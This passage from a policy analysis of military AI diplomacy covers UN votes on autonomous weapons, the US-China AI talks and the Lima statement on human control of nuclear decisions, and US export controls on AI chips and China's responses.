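| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115, 8, 44 | Against | Against | For or abstained |
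| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Did not vote against |

Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the 2026 text was more demanding and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The American vote changed the most. On 29 October 2026 the United States and Russia both voted no, as did Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

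No other NATO member voted against the resolution. Belgium was one of the seven states that proposed a protocol within a year, and Norway, Portugal, Spain and Sweden were among the countries that had said they were ready to negotiate in 2025. If states sided with their allies and against their rivals, nearly the opposite would have happened. Rivalry also cannot explain why the American vote changed between 2024 and 2025, since Russia was a rival in both years. The more likely cause is the change of administration in Washington, which also brought the broader hostility to UN rules on AI described earlier.

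Washington and Moscow share an interest in keeping their freedom to build these weapons. Oye calls this deadlock, and it can make two rivals effective partners in preventing an agreement even when they don't coordinate. The two governments openly disagreed about observers' rights in the same month. China has as much reason to want freedom of action, but its narrow definition lets it avoid the diplomatic consequences of voting no.

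### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process", inspired by the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The best argument for leaving is that waiting will not change the incentives in Geneva. Russia can block a treaty in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026, and armies will have put more autonomous weapons into service by then. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots* that humanitarian groups warn military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

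A treaty can also affect states that never join it, as the landmine ban did. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the ban made the weapons harder to sell, and in 2016 the last American manufacturer said it would stop making them. But the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. Shaming states would be harder with autonomous weapons, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose its target.

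The case for staying in the CCW rests on its membership, which, as the Dutch government stresses in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, includes all the major military powers. Without them, most parties to a ban would be giving up weapons they were not going to build. A treaty outside the CCW might also divide NATO, because Poland and the Baltic states, which sponsored the draft articles with the United States, would be unlikely to accept limits that did not bind Russia. And it could adopt a definition that the major powers had no part in writing, giving them another reason not to join.

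That argument depends on how likely the major powers are to accept something eventually. The mandate offers a fair test. If the United States and Russia agree in 2027 to draft even one prohibition that goes beyond existing law, staying will have been worthwhile. If the draft contains none by the end of that year, another year of talks in Geneva is unlikely to help.

Supporters could also use the CCW to write a text and then take it to the General Assembly, where they would need only a majority. Governments took the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, to the General Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it and later said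 it would not ratify it.

This seems the best course for the treaty's supporters, because it uses the next two years without letting Russia decide the outcome. They would lose some influence, since Russia and the United States would have less reason to bargain over a text that the majority might adopt anyway. A treaty made this way could set a standard for more than a hundred armed forces and might attract China later. In the near term, relations between American and Chinese forces would still depend more on what the two governments settle directly. They began to do so in Shenzhen that same week when, by the American account, they agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI.

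## The US-China talks of 2023 and 2024

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI in October 2019, more than four years before their governments held any talks on AI. John Allen, a retired general and then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, led the American side. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who had moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, led the Chinese side. The official talks ran from November 2023 to November 2024, and their main result was one sentence about nuclear weapons that both presidents accepted.

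### What the experts prepared

Diplomats call such meetings Track II when no serving officials take part, and Track 1.5 when some attend in a private capacity. Allen's and Fu's groups had met three times when Zheng reported on their agenda in *China-US relations*. They had discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, how to keep such weapons within international law, and how humans should oversee them. Fu said the experts thought armies would inevitably put AI into weapons, so they were looking for ways to govern its use.

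Brookings and Tsinghua kept the meetings going for more than five years. Their most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms, published in instalments. The glossary is useful because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may mean software that fails unexpectedly, while a Chinese official may hear a proposal about national security. The two governments later had the same problem. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reports that the agenda for their first AI meeting included how each country defined "risk" and "safety".

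Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, cite a count of eight unofficial US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024. They complain that most participants came from foreign policy or the military and too few from industry or engineering. A separate channel partly filled that gap. According to the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (2024), whose president led the Chinese side, it brought together Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, in August 2024.

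It is hard to tell how much the experts influenced their governments. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, says the unofficial talks had a tangible effect on policy but gives no example. Human oversight was on Allen and Fu's agenda years before the presidents endorsed it for nuclear weapons. But American officials were also publicly pressing China to make that commitment, so the Chinese government could have heard of the idea without a Track II meeting.

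### Washington and California, November 2023

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. The two governments had not held arms control talks since 2018. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the subjects as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, outer space, conventional arms control, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The State Department spoke of nuclear weapons and outer space, and neither government mentioned AI.

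The Americans mostly wanted to know why China was building so many nuclear weapons and where it would stop. A senior US official said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them" (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the Chinese were disappointed too, because they had hoped for some sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor and saw none (Kulacki, 2024, *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*).

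Biden and Xi met nine days later at Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they restored most of the military contacts that China had broken off in August 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. There had been rumours of a specific agreement on AI, but none followed, as CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) notes. Five months later, the two sides had made little progress in deciding what their experts would do.

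### Geneva, May 2024

The experts held their only round of talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The comparison below uses the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
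| Others present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Defence officials listed | None | None |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI |
| Global rules | Build a consensus on safe and trustworthy AI; no mention of the UN | The UN should take the lead |
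| Military AI and nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention |

Both sides called the exchange constructive, but neither announced an agreement. American officials had said beforehand that they expected no joint statement. They had also ruled out negotiating over the subject China cared about most, American technology restrictions, chiefly those on advanced chips. A senior official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that Washington did not want joint research either, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. CNAS had predicted in April that China would be tempted to complain about export controls and the United States about human rights, and had advised both to move on quickly to subjects such as methods for testing AI.

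The two governments also seem to have viewed the meeting differently. Washington sent officials who worked on technology and national security. Geopolitechs points out that Beijing put its North America department in charge rather than its arms control department, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with the United States. The official who briefed reporters before the meeting had also complained about China's military use of AI, so military matters may well have come up, even if neither government wanted to say so.

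In late August Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. That round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government appears to have explained why.

Timing was probably a major reason the second round never took place. The governments had needed six months to arrange the first round after Woodside, and another six months from late August would have run past the end of Biden's term. With an election ten weeks away, China also had little reason to make promises to officials who might soon leave office. The dispute over arms sales to Taiwan is a less convincing explanation, because Wang agreed to the second round six weeks after China had cited those sales as its reason for halting the arms control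 talks. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman found that the Trump administration had not said whether it wanted to continue the AI dialogue. The two countries did not agree on a new one until May 2026.

### China halts the arms control talks

China had publicly confirmed that halt on 17 July 2024, after American officials had complained for weeks that Beijing would not agree to a second round of the Stewart-Sun consultations. Asked about it at a press briefing, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the responsibility lay fully with the United States. He said China would keep communicating on arms control if Washington respected its "core interests" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

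*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales that the State Department had approved since the November consultation. They were worth just over $1 billion in total and included $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. Congress had also set aside $2 billion to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

The two governments disagree about what arms control talks are for. In the American view, rivals need them most when relations are bad, because that is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. VOA reported that Matthew Miller, the State Department spokesman, said China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in making arms control wait until other disputes are resolved, and that this made an arms race more likely. In the Chinese view, talks depend on a minimum of political trust. Discussing nuclear restraint while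 Washington armed Taiwan, which China considers its own territory, would suggest that the arms sales did no harm to the relationship. Kulacki adds that Lin's phrase about the political atmosphere probably also covered issues other than Taiwan, including tariffs, limits on technology and American military activity near China.

China has suspended talks to show displeasure before, most clearly when it cut military contacts in 2022. Washington wants information about Chinese forces from such meetings, and Beijing loses little by cancelling them because it would withhold that information anyway. In 2024 China stopped the nuclear consultations but let the military contacts continue, and in August it agreed to a video call between regional commanders. If Taiwan had been the only reason, one might have expected China to stop the military contacts too, as it had two years earlier. Americans also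 kept asking about the size of China's arsenal at the consultations, so the arms sales may have given Beijing a good reason to leave talks it already disliked. Lin's statement doesn't show which motive was stronger.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that states should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", wording close to that of Chinese documents. The presidents signed nothing, and each government published its own account.

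The accounts match closely on nuclear weapons. The main Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one about military AI. A ministry spokesperson's account a few hours later includes both, so the omission was probably a matter of emphasis. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* notes that China put the nuclear sentence at the end of the main text, and takes this as a possible sign of reluctance.

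The wording is narrow. It applies to the *decision* to use nuclear weapons and does not define "human control". A state would break it by letting a program order a launch without a person's approval. It could do nearly everything else with AI and still comply:

- use software to decide whether radar and satellite signals show an incoming attack;
- let a program rank the possible responses and recommend one to the president;
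- use AI to plan nuclear targets or to steer a missile after launch;
- build conventional weapons that find and attack the other side's radars, submarines or missile launchers on their own.

Early warning is probably the most serious gap. Suppose that on any given day of a crisis there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the other side attacks. A warning program detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. Over 100,000 such days it would detect 99 of the 100 real attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. A president who hears that the program is "99 per cent accurate" may believe that an attack is almost certain and retaliate against one that never happened, even though a human controlled the decision throughout.

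Something similar nearly happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. An officer who depends on one program to combine all the radar, satellite and intelligence data may not have such an independent reason to doubt it. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, argues more generally that AI enters nuclear systems at many places, so keeping it away from "the button" addresses only a small part of the danger.

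Conventional weapons matter too, because AI could help the stronger side find missiles that the weaker side relies on hiding. Qi warns that the weaker side may then fear it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. The Lima wording does not address that fear, because a human leader would still be making the decision to launch.

#### Compared with the promise of 2022

The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, in a joint paper for a review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Their promise covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on using nuclear weapons, which includes warning, intelligence and the transmission of orders. The Seoul summit later adopted the same wording. But the promise allows AI in early warning as long as people stay involved, nobody has said which actions are critical, and there are no inspections.

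The three governments could agree on the wider text partly because they don't aim nuclear weapons at one another. The Lima agreement covers less, but it includes China, a rival that had refused to endorse similar wording at the Seoul summit two months earlier. When a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied, without elaborating, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

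#### A cheap promise, and why it may still have mattered

The statement looks like another case close to harmony, since the United States gave up almost nothing by making it and China does not seem to have given up anything it wanted either. The United States had made the wider promise two years before, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration had put an explicit prohibition into a national security memo in October. Xi and a few other leaders control Chinese nuclear weapons very tightly, and a ruling party that insists on commanding its army is unlikely to let a program decide whether to launch them. Sullivan said he did not think anybody was about to do so. Paul Scharre had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" when the Geneva talks opened, in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*.

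Neither government could be sure the other would always keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its leaders were dead, and its designers reportedly considered leaving the officers out. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States and more reason to fear such an attack, so an American planner could reasonably wonder whether China might automate retaliation. Xi's public agreement to keep humans in control makes that somewhat less likely. Even a small gain in confidence can matter in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to.

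Sullivan argued more broadly that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", and that the real danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in these fields. Once Xi had endorsed the principle, Chinese officials and scholars could discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Americans more safely. Qi's article is a small example, since it cites the statement as a political foundation for a crisis channel and other work on reducing risk.

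This argument depends on someone taking further steps after the Lima agreement, and for a year and a half nobody did. Sullivan had warned that further steps might not follow. When asked whether he had any assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the two governments could agree on a principle than that the principle changed what they did. It would look more important if evidence emerged that either side had dropped or redesigned a system because of it, or if the two governments used it to begin talks on warning systems.

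The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, written after the Geneva talks, suggests that negotiators could divide the nuclear process into steps and bargain over each one, instead of demanding human control over the whole process. For example, the United States might promise full human control of its nuclear targeting if China required human involvement in the final decision. The article considers a formal pact on the whole process highly implausible. The Lima statement fits that forecast because it covered only the last step. Targeting and early warning would be the obvious steps to negotiate next.

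### Secrecy, soldiers and good faith

Going further would require China to reveal more. In 2023 the Pentagon expected it to have over 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, and American officials argue that an unexplained build-up on that scale forces them to plan for the worst. China answers that the American and Russian arsenals are still far larger. A small force also depends more on secrecy than a large one. If China had 300 missiles and an attacker knew where 250 of them were, learning the location of 40 more would leave China with 10 to retaliate with instead of 50. The United States could reveal the locations of 40 missiles and still have hundreds of warheads at sea.

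At an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese experts told the Americans that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and that it did not want as many as the United States. Washington cannot verify either statement, and the growth of China's arsenal makes the second harder to believe. AI makes verification harder still, because a government worried that American software will learn to find its mobile missiles will not want to explain how it hides them or how its own warning software works. The Lima statement required no disclosure, which probably made it easier for China to accept.

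The choice of delegates also limited the talks. Chinese diplomats led both the arms control consultation and the Geneva meeting, but China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. A foreign ministry official may not know what software the army uses and cannot promise that the army will stop using it. The American list for Geneva also had no Pentagon officials. A Chinese diplomat might reply that political principles have to be settled before technical details, and that the foreign ministry is the right body to settle those principles.

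The naval agreement of 1972 is the better model for rules that officers have to follow, because the staffs who ran the ships wrote it. The US and Chinese militaries could have written such rules in their policy talks at the Pentagon in January 2024, or in their regular meetings on safety at sea, which resumed that year. Sullivan wanted the two militaries to keep talking through the change of president, and the Lowy Institute reports that he saw military channels as the way to add detail to the Lima agreement. A rule about how close an armed drone may come to the other side's ships would fit the safety meetings much better than a dialogue led by the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department.

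Each side also doubts the other's sincerity. Some American officials say China acts in bad faith by accepting meetings, revealing nothing and then cancelling them. Kulacki thinks they should reconsider. China sent 17 people to the Shanghai meeting, along with a group of young scientists and analysts, and insisted on a session for the young scholars although the Americans at first objected. A government that wasn't serious about the talks would be unlikely to train the next generation of arms controllers. But one older Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart", and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone because the United States had already mobilised against China. Xi expressed the same distrust in Lima, warning that if the United States always said one thing and did another, it would damage its own image and undermine trust.

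One American suspicion was that China had joined the AI talks mainly to win relief from chip controls. If so, it should have withheld agreement to the nuclear statement until it got some relief. After the Geneva talks, The Diplomat suggested that Beijing might be doing this. In Lima, Xi again complained about the controls and Biden again defended them, but Xi still agreed to the statement. The chip dispute therefore did not block every agreement. But Biden had asked only for a promise that required China to give up very little, and Beijing might well demand concessions in return for one that limited what its armed forces could build.

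## US chip export controls and their effect on talks with China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese officials complained about the restrictions in Geneva, Xi repeated the complaint in Lima, and some scholars in both countries think the dispute makes agreements on military AI harder to reach. But tighter controls have not always prevented diplomacy. The two governments agreed to hold AI talks four weeks after Washington tightened the controls in 2023. Washington tightened them again on 16 November 2026, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

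### Why armed forces want advanced chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and AI chips do thousands of them at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, set out the US government's military case for controlling these chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said China also used such computers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its own citizens.

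The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chip sales to China's civilian companies as well as to its army. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China encourages companies and universities to share technology with its armed forces, so an American seller often can't tell where a general-purpose chip will end up. That worry is reasonable, but acting on it means the controls fall mostly on firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose main business is not weapons. Beijing can therefore plausibly describe the restrictions as an attack on Chinese industry.

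The controls are also fairly loosely connected to weapons. A drone can use a small chip, far below any American limit, to recognise a tank, and an army can adapt a model that someone else has trained and published. The controls matter more for the largest models, which armed forces might use for intelligence analysis, planning and cyberattacks.

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced production machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and most of the fast memory comes from South Korea. The US government can reach foreign manufacturers through its foreign direct product rule, which requires a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the government used this rule against Huawei, the leading Chinese designer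 of AI chips, effectively forcing foreign factories to stop making its Ascend 910. Two years later Huawei was selling a new version made in mainland China, but the factory's most advanced production lines had very limited capacity. China therefore has more trouble making enough good chips than designing them.

### The threshold of 4,800

The 2022 rule applied to chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

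Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls with the A800 and H800, two chips for China that calculated as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought these chips under the controls by dropping the data-exchange test, so a processing-performance score of 4,800 or more was enough to restrict a chip. The bureau announced the change on 17 October and it took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

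The revision also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips to do the work of one large one. For data-centre chips, the limits were:

- a score of 4,800 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92, which put a chip in the most restricted tier;
- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, which put it in a lower tier that exporters could sometimes sell after notifying the government.

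The table works out the score for several chips.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second × bits | Score | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | About half |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, for gaming PCs | 660.8 × 8 | 5,286 | 10% above |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 × 16 | 12,032 | 2.5 times |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.4 × 16 | 15,830 | 3.3 times |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 | 20,919 | 4.4 times |

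The figure for the H200's speed comes from AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains that the H100 has the same score because both chips contain the same processor. The H200 has more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside these limits. Its score of 2,368 is slightly below 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), slightly below 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* reports that Nvidia also made a slower version of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, because the original was 10 per cent too fast to sell in China.

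The performance score used in US export controls measures calculation speed but not memory speed. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so it is better at running a trained model than its score suggests. A limit on one measure encourages engineers to improve another. After SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, American and Soviet designers put more warheads on each missile.

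### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales there. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chips and discouraging companies from buying them.

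In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, whose performance score under US export rules is 6.7 times the H20's. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) dates the formal change to 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had refused licences by default. They now reviewed applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The new score limit was more than four times the old threshold, and AMD's MI325X was just below it.

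The conditions included independent testing in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese buyer. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Others in Washington disagreed, and the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* called such sales a substantial departure from a strategy of denying powerful computing to rivals.

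China was slow to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. On 13 January, Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said Beijing was "rejecting" the chip. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). According to the same paper, Beijing saw the tariff as a tax on China's own development, and the testing raised fears of tampering and hidden access.

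Some chips reached China later. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a fraction of the market price. Either Nvidia sold most of those chips at other times or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

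### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. An engineer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on a computer in Malaysia without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos on shopping and social media sites.

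Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000, whether the chips are in one data centre or in several linked ones. Based on each chip's score, that equals about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s, which would have a combined score of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The threshold is low enough to cover a large training run, but a company could still rent a few hundred chips for smaller work.

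The bureau also required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met.

The rule's timing had a lot to do with a scandal in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after reports of an affair with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible illegal diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export law. Huang had been a leading advocate of sales to China, and a former Commerce official told Reuters that the revelations had called his case for those sales into question. The Commerce Department took the unusual step of disowning its own rule, saying in the Bureau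 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text and ordered its release. Trump said that one camp in the administration wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

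### China's countermeasures

China has often answered chip controls with controls on minerals. Three days after the United States revised its chip controls in October 2023, China required export permits for graphite, which battery makers need. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of advanced memory and more chip-making equipment, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

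Rare earths are China's strongest tool of retaliation. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets for drone motors, missiles and cars, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven of them in response to American tariffs. In October, after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing expanded the controls to cover goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. The new rules also required case-by-case approval for exports used in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses.

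Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Washington suspended its subsidiaries rule and China suspended its October controls until November 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society warns of a cycle in which "every control invites retaliation" in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published after the May 2026 summit. The truce also supports a more hopeful reading, since each government suspended a measure that seriously worried the other.

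On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict Chinese companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps. Already published technology would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

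The draft probably does little immediate harm to the United States, which was already pushing Chinese AI out of its government. Four days after the draft, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported Beijing's protest at an American order telling civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The draft matters more as a legal basis for withholding technology later, and as something China could offer to relax in a negotiation.

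Beijing first responded to the November rule with statements. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

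### Safety talks that look like containment

Suppose an American official proposes that both countries slow the use of AI in some dangerous military role. Chinese officials know that the US is already withholding chips to slow Chinese military AI, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has published this as its purpose. The proposal may be sincere, but they would find it hard to distinguish from another attempt to slow China's military AI.

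In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2025) writes that China views US chip export controls as an effort to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony, and that the resulting mistrust has "severely narrowed the space for dialogue". This is good evidence of how a well-informed Chinese scholar who favours talks sees the controls, but weaker evidence about the decisions of Chinese leaders. Xiao also blames the broader rivalry, not only the chip controls.

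The H200 decision may have increased the suspicion. For three years, American officials had said that such chips were too dangerous to sell to China, and then the government allowed sales with a 25 per cent tariff. American officials can reply that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but a Chinese official could still conclude that the security argument had been partly a pretext.

Suspicion about motives may give way when both governments see the same danger. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to DigiChina, writes that Chinese officials first treated the claims about Mythos as hype or an excuse to keep China out. They later began to worry that such systems could attack Chinese networks, which gave Beijing its own reason to discuss safeguards.

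### Relief as the price of talks

Beijing could also refuse to discuss military AI until Washington relaxes the controls. The Fudan analysis comes close to recommending this, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in their AI dialogue. In their November statements, the two ministries treated the new rule as a breach of a wider understanding between the presidents.

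So far, China has not acted as if it strictly requires relief from US chip controls in exchange for cooperation. It attended the Geneva talks and accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons without getting any relief. When the United States offered relief by allowing sales of the H200 chip, China blocked most of the purchases to protect its own chip industry.

That last decision also reduces what the United States could get from China in return for easing its controls. Cao, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that the H200 outperformed every AI chip Chinese companies then sold. But *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* found that Chinese chips could already match the H20, and Fudan puts their share of the Chinese market at more than 41 per cent in 2025. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, expects existing Nvidia chips to sustain companies'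 current operations for another six to twelve months. Chen says in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that domestic chips can handle many of the tasks involved in running models, but that training the next generation will be harder. If China badly wants any controls eased, they are more likely to be those on production equipment, which would help it make its own chips.

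### Fear of freezing a lead or a lag

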